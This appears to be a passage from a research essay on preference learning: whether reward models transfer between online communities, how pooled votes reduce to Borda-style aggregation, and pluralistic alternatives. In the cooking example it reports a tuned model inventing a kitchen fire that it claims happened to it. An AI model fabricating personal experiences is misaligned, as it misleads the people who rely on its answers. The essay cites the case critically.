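Tikhonov and Ivanov explain this asymmetry only briefly. They think that audiences share some preferences, such as for a clear punchline or a subverted expectation, while other preferences are specific to one community. They also say that the Reddit jokes have strong regularities of topic and style, and that visibility and timing affect the votes. The Reddit model may have reached 83% partly by learning regularities that don't help predict preferences elsewhere. The ScaleAI model couldn't learn those, so it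 may have relied more on the shared preferences, which also help on Reddit. This is consistent with the results, but the researchers didn't test it.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that strong models trained on a weaker model's preference labels can also do well on data like their training data but fail on other preference datasets. Training seems to pull the models towards features of the original data.

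The asymmetry in the joke results is also uncertain. When the language model rated each joke separately instead of comparing two, the ScaleAI model scored 46% on Reddit, which is worse than guessing. The Reddit model still did little better than guessing, with 51% on ScaleAI and 54% on Humor Arena. But the three audiences never judged the same jokes, so differences in the jokes, rather than in people's tastes, may explain the failure.

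Hessel and Lee (2019), in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, used a measure that makes such results easier to compare. They calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing disappears when it trains on a different community. The share that remains is:

share kept = (accuracy after training elsewhere − 50%) / (accuracy after training locally − 50%)

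On the Humor Arena jokes, the Reddit model scored 1 of a possible 27 points above 50%, or about 4% of them, and the ScaleAI model scored 16, or 59%. The Humor Arena model scored only 61% on ScaleAI, but that is 11 of a possible 14 points above 50%, or 79%.

Hessel and Lee studied which posts divide a community. They collected about 15,000 posts from six subreddits, none later than early 2014. In each subreddit, they compared the posts with the lowest share of upvotes, typically about two-thirds, with those that had more than 90% upvotes. Their models predicted which group a post belonged to from its wording, the wording of early comments, the speed of replies and the shape of the discussion, such as whether people mostly replied to the post or to each other.

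Wording helped most with predictions within a subreddit but transferred worst to others. When tested on r/AskMen using all the features from the first hour, a model trained on that subreddit was right 65.6% of the time, while one trained on r/AskWomen was right 55.8% of the time, keeping only 37% of the advantage over 50% chance. For models that used only the speed and shape of the replies, switching between these two forums made very little difference.

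Preferences learned in one community may predict another's poorly because the same phrase can come up in different discussions. Posts that mentioned "my parents" tended to be controversial on r/personalfinance, where people wrote about living with them, but not on r/relationships, where people wrote about their parents' divorce. Some phrases predict controversy in more than one community. For example, posts containing "do you think" tended to be controversial on both r/AskMen and r/AskWomen.

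Reward models score only the text of a prompt and an answer. A chatbot's reply has no discussion under it yet, so they can't use the discussion pattern that transferred best. However, Hessel and Lee averaged an older text representation over all the comments, and they expected better methods to transfer better. Their models also predicted whether a community would be divided, not which of two answers it would prefer.

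Researchers have also tried to build reward models that transfer well. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury train a reward model to predict choices in one domain while making its internal representations of that domain and a new one as similar as possible. They need no preference labels from the new domain because they assume that preferences express concepts that apply in both. This could stop a model from relying on topics popular on Reddit when it judges jokes from elsewhere. But if the new community dislikes what the original one likes, the training data won't show it.

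### Writing answers for another forum

Developers usually want a model that writes good answers, not one that only predicts votes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained small models on SHP pairs from r/AskEngineers and had them answer questions from both r/AskEngineers and r/AskCulinary. An LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, compared each answer with the one that Reddit voters had preferred and picked the more helpful. These are some of the models' win rates:

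| Model | Training on r/AskEngineers | Engineering questions | Cooking questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation, then DPO | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | None | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Imitation | 61.3% | 64.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Imitation, then DPO | 60.3% | 57.5% |

For every training method tested, win rates on the two forums differed by at most about 8 points, and many models did better on the cooking forum. The researchers suggest that qualities such as clarity and directness transfer easily between question-and-answer forums.

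A small gap doesn't prove that any preferences transferred, though. Llama won 61.4% of the cooking comparisons before any training on Reddit data, and 61.5% after training on the engineers' answers and votes. Even on engineering questions, DPO added nothing to what Llama had gained from imitation, so by this judge's standard, Llama had learned nothing from the votes that could transfer.

OLMo's results are less encouraging. Imitating the engineers raised its win rate on cooking by 7 points, but DPO on their votes then erased the whole gain. Four other preference-tuning methods also left OLMo worse at cooking than imitation alone had. On engineering questions, only one of the five methods lowered its win rate by more than about a point. The engineers' preferences may have suited cooking badly, but Llama showed no such pattern, so the cause may be the model rather than the communities.

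A large gap can also be misleading, because much of it may exist before training. In another part of the experiment, the researchers trained models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles. After imitation and DPO, Llama won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 58.1% on news, a gap of 32 points, but the untrained model already had a gap of 29. DPO had raised Llama's win rate on news from 36.1% to 58.1%, so a good deal did transfer, although OLMo gained less than 3 points.

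All these win rates depend on the judge. GPT-5-nano scored the answers for both forums on general helpfulness, and its instructions didn't name the forum, so it could easily have missed things that r/AskCulinary's voters would dislike. One person on that forum asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, and wondered whether they stop the dripping fat from smoking. The Llama model tuned on engineers' votes explained at length how fat burns on a bare pan and starts fires, and added that this had once happened to it. A version that had also imitated r/AskCulinary's answers wrote about stock and gravy. Karouzos and colleagues use such answers to show that a model can still reason like an engineer about cooking and be judged helpful. The invented fire seems a worse fault than the engineering. The comparison was also an easy one, because the Reddit answer recommended putting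 potatoes under the bird and never answered the question.

The researchers also tried a judge instructed to act as a culinary expert and to prefer ordinary kitchen terms to engineering jargon. Under this judge, models trained only on r/AskEngineers lost about 3 to 4 points. But the instructions reflect the researchers' idea of what r/AskCulinary likes, which may not be accurate, since in SHP's raspberry example voters there preferred the answer about an enzyme.

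Five volunteers checked the first judge by comparing a sample of the answers themselves. They agreed with it between 62% and 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. They didn't need to know anything about cooking, so this shows that the judge chooses roughly as a general reader would, rather than as a regular on r/AskCulinary would. In a separate sample, the judge preferred a larger Llama model's answers to the original r/AskCulinary answers 97.5% of the time. The larger model may well write better answers, but a judge that so rarely prefers the forum's answers is weak evidence of what its members like. A language model that Tikhonov and Ivanov simply asked to pick the better of two jokes agreed with people less often than this judge did, only 32% to 41% of the time.

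### Three things called transfer

Researchers use "transfer" for three different achievements, and a model can manage one without the others.

Training on one community's preferences can help a model learn another's from fewer labels. Anthropic's experiments are good evidence of this. The two communities don't have to agree, because the new labels can override what the model learned from the old ones. Even training first on a mildly scrambled ranking of symbols reduced the training needed later. But if a developer has no labels from the new community, they can't correct the model in this way.

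If the goal is to predict a new community's votes accurately, agreement between the communities does matter, but an average can hide the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose two forums prefer the same answer in nine pairs out of ten and opposite answers in the tenth. A model that has learned one forum's preferences perfectly will score 90% on the other but be wrong every time the two disagree. Real data may be somewhat like this. Naming the subreddit barely improved the ComPO reward models' accuracy, perhaps because the preferred answer in most pairs has features that most communities like. To find out whether a model has learned a community's own norms, researchers would have to report its accuracy separately on pairs where the communities disagree.

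The last is endorsement, meaning that members of the new community would accept the model's answer as good. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee this, because a preference pair has a winner even if members would reject both answers. Humor Arena let visitors say that they liked both jokes or that both were bad, but Tikhonov and Ivanov discarded those responses when they trained their models. Preference tuning can also produce answers unlike any the voters have seen, such as a cooking tip in which a chatbot claims to remember a kitchen fire.

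Tikhonov and Ivanov tried the Humor Arena preferences on a new audience, the human judges of an international contest. They generated 50 candidate jokes for each prompt, used the preferences to choose among them, and submitted the results. Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. But strong models had written the candidates, and the researchers didn't report how randomly chosen candidates would have done, so it isn't clear how much the preferences helped.

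A direct test on r/AskCulinary would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show regular members unlabeled answers from models trained on engineers' votes, cooks' votes and no votes, and give them the option of rejecting every answer. They could also ask the moderators which answers they would delete, since that is hard to infer from a forum's votes.

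## What happens to conflicting values when communities are pooled

Pooling means training one model on preferences from several communities without telling it which community each preference came from. This just provides more data if the communities want the same things, but if they want opposite things, the model still has to give each answer a single score, and the arithmetic of training determines which community's preference that score favors.

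### Two forums that disagree about jokes

Suppose community A supplies 60% of the preference pairs and community B supplies 40%. In 95% of each community's pairs, one answer is better by a standard both communities share, such as clarity, and voters in each community pick that answer 75% of the time. In the other 5%, the contested pairs, one answer includes a joke and the other is serious. A's voters pick the answer with the joke 80% of the time, while B's voters pick it 25% of the time.

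In the pooled data, joking wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 25% = 58% of the contested pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training recovers the pooled choice rates if some set of scores can reproduce them, and otherwise finds the closest fit. So with enough data, the reward model will score a joking answer about 0.32 higher than an equally good serious one.

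A second model that knows which community each pair came from can predict each community's choices separately. These are the two models' accuracies:

| Pairs | Pooled model | Model told the community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared standard | 75% | 75% |
| Contested, from A | 80% | 80% |
| Contested, from B | 25% | 75% |
| All | 74.15% | 75.15% |

The pooled model picks the joking answer in every contested pair, so it is wrong about B's majority every time. Yet the last row shows a gain of only one point from community labels, and a developer who looks only there may reasonably decide that they aren't worth the trouble. Naming the subreddit gave similarly small gains in the ComPO experiment. Either rare conflicts or communities that hardly disagree would produce gains of that size.

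B supplies 40% of the data, but a model trained only on A's votes would rank every contested pair the same way as the pooled model. Both would be right on 72.5% of B's pairs, compared with 75% for a model trained on B's own votes. By Hessel and Lee's measure, the A-only model therefore keeps 90% of the B-trained model's advantage over guessing when transferred to B. Adding B's votes only reduces the reward difference in favour of joking from 1.39 to 0.32.

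### How tuning turns a small lead into a habit

A reward difference of 0.32 accurately describes a 58–42 split, but preference tuning doesn't preserve the split. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived what happens when there are two possible answers and a share p of choices favours one of them:

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

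Here β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a *smaller* β means stronger tuning. (It is the inverse of the β in Christian and colleagues' formula.) Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1.

With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the model jokes half the time on these questions before tuning, its odds of joking at the optimum of tuning are (0.58/0.42)^10, or about 25 to 1, so it jokes about 96% of the time. If A had supplied all the data, it would joke 99.9999% of the time.

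Real training can stop well short of the optimum. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports tuning Llama 3.1 on everyday choices, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each reward model learned from pairs that always favoured the same side. With a penalty equivalent to a β of 0.1, the tuned models chose the favoured side on only 57% of new questions, compared with 50% before tuning. With a penalty a fifth as large, they chose it on 90%.

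Each of those reward models was trained on fewer than 260 pairs, so it may have scored the two sides almost equally. The 57% is also rough, because at that setting the models assigned little probability to either permitted answer. The 96% in the joking example is best read as the figure that full training on plentiful data would approach, not as a forecast.

### The winner depends on who supplies the data

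If A's share of the data falls below about 45%, joking loses. This table keeps everyone's preferences the same, along with the even starting odds and the β of 0.1, and changes only A's share:

| A's share of pairs | Contested pairs won by joking | Joking at the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 63.5% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 58% | 96% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% |
| 40% | 47% | 23% |
| 30% | 41.5% | 3% |

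These shares can change for reasons unrelated to jokes. Suppose A supplies 40% of the pairs, and B's moderators start deleting weak answers, which halves the number of pairs from B. A's share rises to 57%, and joking at the optimum rises from 23% to 93%, although neither community's preferences have changed. Strict moderation may have reduced r/AskHistorians' share of SHP in the same way.

Once A supplies more than 62.5% of the pairs, joking wins even if B's voters reject it every single time.

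### Reward models as a voting system

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out the general rule behind results like these. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the joking example, the hidden context is the community. In other cases, it could be a voter's income or the instructions a paid worker followed.

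They proved that a reward model trained with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other candidate answers, across all the voters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins more often must end up with the higher score.

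The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can score every answer independently. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO follows the same rule.

When there are only two answers, the Borda winner is the one with more votes. With three, the Borda winner can lose to another answer head to head. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three people rank blue above red above green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, and red beats green by five votes to none. The Borda count adds up each colour's votes from these comparisons, so red wins with 7, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2. Blue would have won if green had not been an option.

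The result can therefore depend on which answers happen to be in the data. Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two equally large groups of voters and three answers. When the third answer's share of the sampled answers rose from 2% to 4%, the other two swapped places, and more data would not have changed this. According to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies of an answer can have a similar effect. This matters on a forum, where a dozen people may post the same joke in slightly different words.

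Borda's main advantage is that it favours answers that are widely acceptable. Suppose the two forums also had serious answers that end with one joke, which I'll label "mixed" in this table:

| Comparison | A | B | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joking beats serious | 80% | 25% | 58% |
| Joking beats mixed | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Mixed beats serious | 75% | 45% | 63% |

Community A still likes the joking answer best, and community B the serious one. But the mixed answer wins an average of 57.5% of its pooled comparisons, compared with 53% for the joking answer and 39.5% for the serious one. The pooled model would therefore give the mixed answer the highest score, which looks like a sensible compromise.

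A compromise can also be something that hardly anyone wants. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of readers, one that strongly prefers long summaries, one that strongly prefers short ones, and one that slightly prefers medium ones. The Borda count ranks medium first, although readers would be more satisfied on average with either long or short summaries. Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans whether they would consider an electric car. Of the four possible answers, the Borda winner was only the second or third choice among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The researchers estimated the strength of each group's preferences from its survey answers, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it affects chatbots.

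#### Strong feelings and voting cycles

The Borda count also gives little weight to how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few users who need them.

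The same thing can happen with jokes. If B's voters picked the joking answer only 8% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula would give their preference a strength of −2.44, compared with +1.39 for A's. The average over all the votes would be slightly against joking, but joking would still win 51% of the contested pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover this kind of average from anonymous comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much this can lower average satisfaction. According to Halpern and colleagues, the worst case for a Borda winner gets worse as people choose their preferred answer more consistently, presumably because consistent choices reveal less about how much they care.

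Anonymous comparisons also can't distinguish people who don't care from people who are deeply divided. Imagine three equally large communities with these rankings:

- joking, serious, mixed
- serious, mixed, joking
- mixed, joking, serious

Suppose the pooled annotators prefer a joking answer to a serious one by two to one, a serious answer to a mixed one by two to one, and a mixed answer to a joking one by two to one. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the reward model gives all three the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That result is for preferences in general, and the preferences of real communities may be more orderly.

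Finally, Borda gives voters a reason to exaggerate. If everyone in B rejected every joke, including the ones they liked, joking's share of the pooled vote would fall from 58% to 48% and B would win. Most forum members probably don't vote with a chatbot in mind, but paid annotators and visitors to Arena know their choices affect models.

### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. The simpler version outputs an average and a spread, and predicts choices with this formula:

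P(A beats B) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Φ gives the percentage of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A small spread best predicts votes on answers that voters agree about, while a large spread works better for answers that often lose to worse ones and beat better ones. In the two forums, joking answers should get a large spread, because even good jokes lose in B and even poor jokes win in A.

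The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where paid workers judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the answers explains. The rest comes from hidden context. For the simpler version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness pairs and 0.77 on the harmlessness pairs, but only 0.53 when they pooled the two. The method detected the conflict even though its data didn't include which instructions the workers had followed.

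The researchers also tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, preferred it for 32.1% when the researchers compared average scores, but for only 13.4% when they compared scores near the bottom of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, 2 points below the ordinary model's.

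Using the low end of the range makes sense when one side of a disagreement is worried about danger. But it also determines whose norms prevail, because it penalizes any answer people disagree about. On the two forums, it would tend to favour serious answers, even though forum A supplies most of the data.

A large spread could come from two communities with different values, from careless voters, or from instructions that people read differently. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the researchers said that the method's main use is detection and that a large spread should prompt developers to look at their data more carefully.

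### Does pooling hide conflicts of value?

The claim that transfer and pooling hide conflicts of value instead of resolving them depends on five premises:

1. Communities sometimes prefer opposite answers to the same question because their values differ.
2. The model can't tell which community's preference applies.
3. It therefore favours one answer, with a score that doesn't reveal whether people were divided or indifferent.
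4. Average accuracy barely changes when the model gets the losing community's contested choices wrong.
5. Nobody has given that community a good reason, a fair procedure or a compromise it accepts.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that developers treat disagreement as noise when they average preferences, and that the harm adds up, so someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three ways.

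The arithmetic supports the premises about scores and accuracy. The other three are more open to challenge.

Most communities agree about a lot, including readability and a preference for supportive comments over toxic ones. Pooling hides no conflict on these matters, and a small forum benefits from everyone else's data. However, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features may rank two answers the wrong way round even when every voter agrees about them, because the same few weights also have to fit all the other comparisons. Large reward models are more flexible, so the proof shows only that this failure is possible.

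A pooled model can often infer the community from the question, as ModernBERT probably did in the *VASTU* tests. If the question revealed the community in four out of five contested pairs, the model could get B's majority right in those four, and the second premise would be false for most contested pairs. But people write differently to a chatbot than to a forum. Someone who asks a chatbot why their bread didn't rise, for example, gives no sign of whether they'd welcome a joke.

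Users can also tell a model what they want, but heavy one-sided training can make it worse at following those instructions. Before training, Llama 3.1 could follow instructions to take either side on 88% of Dierking and colleagues' held-out questions. After supervised fine-tuning on one side's answers, it could do so on only 0.9%, usually because it could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the side it had been asked to take. It did better when told to argue for the other side in its own words, though its average rating for doing so still fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. A little training in recognising each side's answers raised the 0.9% figure to above 90%. All the training labels in this test favoured one side, and a 58–42 split would shift a model much less.

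Some disagreement comes from carelessness or indifference. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement among HH-RLHF's raters is probably random. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that hidden context does not harm the ranking if it adds the same kind of random error to every answer. In that case, amplifying the majority's choice can be useful. Voters in the two forums pick the clearer answer only 75% of the time, but users want a chatbot to be clear more often than that. With a β of 0.1 and even starting odds, the optimum gives the clearer answer 99.998% of the time. The same tuning that overrides B on jokes also makes the model reliably clear, and a developer with only the pooled labels can't tell whether a minority of votes reflects a community's values or a collection of mistakes.

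B's members may dislike jokes because they come to the forum with medical questions, while A's members talk about games. Both groups might agree that jokes suit one setting and not the other. The people who posted on both r/wallstreetbets and r/stocks adjusted their manners in this way. The pooled model would still joke in the wrong place, but because it had lost information about the setting, not because the groups' values conflicted. The measured reversals between datasets may also reflect different settings, so they are weak evidence for the first premise.

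The thesis therefore holds only where the question doesn't reveal which community's standard is appropriate, and where people would still disagree after judging the same answers in the same setting. Whether to invite an abusive mother to a wedding may be such a question. Suppose A's voters favour leaving her out and B's favour forgiveness, in the same proportions as for joking. The tuned model could then advise leaving her out 96% of the time, including to people from B, without mentioning that 42% of the choices in its data favoured forgiveness.

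Pooling hides the conflict mainly from the developer. B's members would notice it as soon as they asked the model for advice, though they couldn't know that their own votes had been outnumbered.

### What would count as resolving the conflict

One way to resolve a conflict is to give a reason why one side is mistaken. If A's voters assume that forgiving an abusive parent always leads to more abuse, evidence about what happens to families who reconcile could change their minds. Votes don't include reasons, so although a commenter may have given an excellent argument, the label records only that the comment won.

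The best defence of pooling is that people can also accept a result they dislike because the procedure was fair. Elections settle disagreements this way without persuading the losers, and Borda is a respectable voting rule. But voters in an election know what they are voting on, who else can vote and how officials will count the ballots. They also learn the result and can try again. Forum members upvote a comment for their own reasons, someone else later turns the totals into a rule for a chatbot, and the filters determine how much each forum counts.

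The voting rule is usually a side effect of a technical choice. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training formulas correspond to different voting rules. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace several people's choices with the majority's. That changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which counts how many rivals an answer beats and ignores the margins. If enough people from both forums judged each contested pair, a 58% majority for joking would be recorded as unanimous before training began. A developer could make pooling fairer through steps outside training, by announcing the rule and the weights in advance and letting the communities object.

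The remaining possibility is a compromise that both sides accept. For the wedding, this might be an answer that explains the case for each choice and asks what the person hopes will happen with their mother afterwards. Pooled training can favour such an answer only if somebody wrote one and voters liked it. Even then, a high score doesn't show that both communities accept it. The mixed answer about jokes came first, winning 57.5% of its comparisons, but B's voters still preferred a serious answer 55% of the time. Some of them may not mind the joke at the end and others may hate it, and the developer would have to ask them to find out.

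## Ways to represent or settle the conflict

Distributional preference learning can show a developer that people disagree about an answer, but the developer still has to decide what the model should do. They can give each community its own model, show users the competing views, write a rule themselves, or ask the people affected.

### A separate model for each community

If r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive want different answers about Rome, a developer can train a model for each. This costs less if the developer keeps one main model and trains a small add-on for each forum, a set of extra numbers that adjusts the main model's behaviour. ComPO does something similar by putting the subreddit's name in the prompt. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM data, argues that a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus" and suggests personalising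 answers instead.

Adaptation suits some uses better than others. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends add-ons for characters in computer games, where each community could shape its own characters without having to agree with the others. For voting advice apps, it recommends a single national process in which parties and citizens' representatives seek consensus.

Most communities have no preference pairs to train on. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose learning from what a community lets stand, meaning the replies that stay up and draw engagement. Their method (DGRO) converts every post and reply into an embedding. Given a new post, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and collects the replies to them. It then scores a candidate reply by how closely it resembles those replies:

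density = average of e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the candidate and one of the collected replies, and σ sets how quickly a reply's contribution falls with distance. If σ is 1, a reply at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.88 to the average, and one at a distance of 2 contributes 0.14. A candidate therefore scores well if many people have written similar things in similar situations. The researchers mark the higher-scoring of two candidates as preferred and train a language model on these pairs with DPO.

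To find out whether density matches what voters like, Gerard and Volkova tested it on SHP. They name five subreddits for this test but report results for seven, which include only three of the five. These are the shares of pairs in which each method picked the comment that voters preferred:

| Subreddit | Density, without vote labels | Reward model trained on votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r/AskHistorians | 72% | 74% |
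| r/AskHR | 71% | 75% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/AskBaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/AskCulinary | 57% | 72% |

Density was nearly as accurate as the reward model on r/AskHistorians, though that result comes from only 164 pairs. On r/AskCulinary, it was not much better than guessing. It was more accurate when voters strongly favoured one comment. Its accuracy also depended on comparing each reply with replies to similar posts. When 1,000 randomly chosen replies were used instead, accuracy fell in every subreddit, to between 49% and 68%.

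The comparison replies included both winning and losing comments, so density measures how typical a reply is rather than how much people liked it. Typical answers often win, but an excellent answer can be unusual. In SHP's raspberry example, voters on r/AskCulinary preferred a reply suggesting an enzyme that few home cooks would think of.

Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to communities that had no preference pairs. Three were support communities for people with eating disorders, and the fourth was on VKontakte, a Russian-language social network, where members document and discuss a conflict. Asking people with eating disorders to compare distressing messages could harm them, so learning from existing posts has an obvious appeal. Three LLM judges compared the answers of a small DGRO model with those of other models for relevance and authenticity. These are DGRO's win rates:

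| Community | Against an ordinary chatbot model | Against a model shown examples in the prompt | Against imitation alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict, VKontakte | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

(The paper's text gives 58.8% instead of 53.8% for the Reddit community.)

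Most of the improvement probably came from simply training on the community's text, since adding the density pairs improved only a little on imitation. Experts also judged 200 examples, and the LLM judges' verdicts matched the expert majority about 78% of the time. But a relevant, authentic-sounding reply can still be bad for someone with an eating disorder.

Gerard and Volkova stress that acceptance is not endorsement. On Twitter, they counted replies and retweets as signs of acceptance, although people also reply to posts they object to. If members of a forum praise each other for fasting, praise for fasting will have a high density, and the method does not correct this. The researchers recommend filtering the data or adding separate safeguards, and they advise against using the method across a whole platform.

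Density also becomes unreliable when no candidate resembles the community's usual replies. In a discussion about the safety of semaglutide from compounding pharmacies, the method had to rank two poor replies. It put an irrelevant sentence about the keto diet above a pharmacist's question about the drug.

#### How well models know a community

Instead of training a model, a developer could describe the community to a capable one. Lin and Wei (2026) tested this in *CommunityBench* with 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each community from its 50 most upvoted posts, and a profile of each discussion from its top 20 comments. The researchers gave 17 models these profiles, a post and about four comments, and asked which comment the community preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time and GPT-4o 39%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

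The models were much better at recognising communities. Given a post, some comments and how the votes divided, GPT-4o picked the right community from a list 84% of the time. Without the votes, it kept 92% of that accuracy. It was evidently far better at identifying what a forum's members discuss than what they like.

Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, which are also the ones that pooled training is most likely to overrule. The models did better with real conversations than with a summary. Newer models may do better, and because the correct answers came from Reddit scores, some of the errors may reflect early posting or herding by voters. Still, a model's ability to imitate how a small community's members write doesn't show that it knows their preferences.

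#### Who belongs to which community

Training a separate model for each community works well when the communities differ in style. For example, readers can get a short or long answer about Rome, whichever they prefer. It works less well for questions like whether to invite an abusive mother to a wedding. Models trained on different forums might give opposite answers, so whoever decides which model a person talks to largely chooses the advice.

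A developer could infer someone's community from their past conversations, but many people belong to several, like those who posted on both r/wallstreetbets and r/stocks. Lin and Wei also used group identities to predict how individuals would answer survey questions, and found that the most useful identity depended on the subject. Religion mattered most for questions about citizenship, and social status for those about the role of government. A single label would therefore mislead the model on some topics.

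It seems better to let users choose a community and change it whenever they like, but they may choose one that already agrees with them and end up in an echo chamber. This matters more for advice about a family conflict than for the length of an answer about Rome, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice made people more convinced they were right and less willing to reconcile.

Training a separate model for each community can also let the majority's norms override the minority's, as pooling does. Some members of r/raisedbynarcissists may be glad they reconciled with their parents, but if they are outvoted, the forum's model will learn to advise against reconciling. People who leave a forum, as some critics of r/wallstreetbets did, no longer count at all. If a model tuned to a forum also posts there, its replies become training data for the next version, which could narrow the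 forum's norms further.

### Showing several communities' views

Instead of choosing one community's answer, a chatbot can report several. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built a system in which small community models advise a larger one. They trained six of these models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news outlets and social media. Each one comments on the user's question. The large model can then summarise all the comments, answer from the one that best fits a viewpoint the user asked for, or estimate how a population would divide. For the estimate, it works out how likely each answer is in light of each comment, then takes a weighted average:

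P(answer) = w₁ × P(answer given comment 1) + w₂ × P(answer given comment 2) + …

The weights are the communities' shares of the population. If two communities make up 60% and 40% of the population, and the model estimates from their comments that 80% of the first and 25% of the second support an option, the weighted estimate of overall support is 58%. The joking example used the same numbers, but here the model can report a 58–42 split instead of joking nearly every time.

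Summaries written this way covered more of the values relevant to a question than the large models' own answers did, whether or not those models were told to reflect diverse values. Human judges also found the summaries more pluralistic. The researchers could fill a gap by adding another community model. One trained on text about Asian cultures brought the system's answers about 5% closer to survey responses from Japan and India, and one for African cultures brought them about 7% closer to responses from Nigeria and Kenya.

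*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most serious evidence against the system, which it tested on health questions. All eight chatbot models tested covered more of the relevant values when simply told to reflect diverse values than when they consulted the community models. The community models had learned from political news and social media, and their comments left out many of the values that matter in health.

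Some successors do without community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) has one model play several roles, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to give several perspectives by itself. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, start from a list of 31 values, such as tradition, fairness and honour. Their system picks the six most relevant to a question and writes a comment for each by shifting a model's internal activity towards that value. Another model then combines the comments. These are the percentages of relevant values that different methods covered on the same health benchmark:

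| Main model | No special instruction | Told to reflect diverse values | Six community models | Six selected values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.1% | 37.9% |

Zheng and colleagues' main results don't include the plain instruction, but Shetty and colleagues tested it with the same seven models. The newer system beat the plain instruction on all seven, though by only 2 to 3 percentage points on five of them. For many uses, adding that one sentence to the prompt may work nearly as well.

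The measure also rewards an answer for mentioning values, whether or not the advice is sound. For the test item "donating a kidney when i have only one", a model gains coverage by reporting cultural and religious attitudes to donation, although the person mainly needs to hear that they can't give up their only kidney. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers state whose judgements define success. In this test, success depends on a list of values attached to each situation, so no community has confirmed that the answer represents its view.

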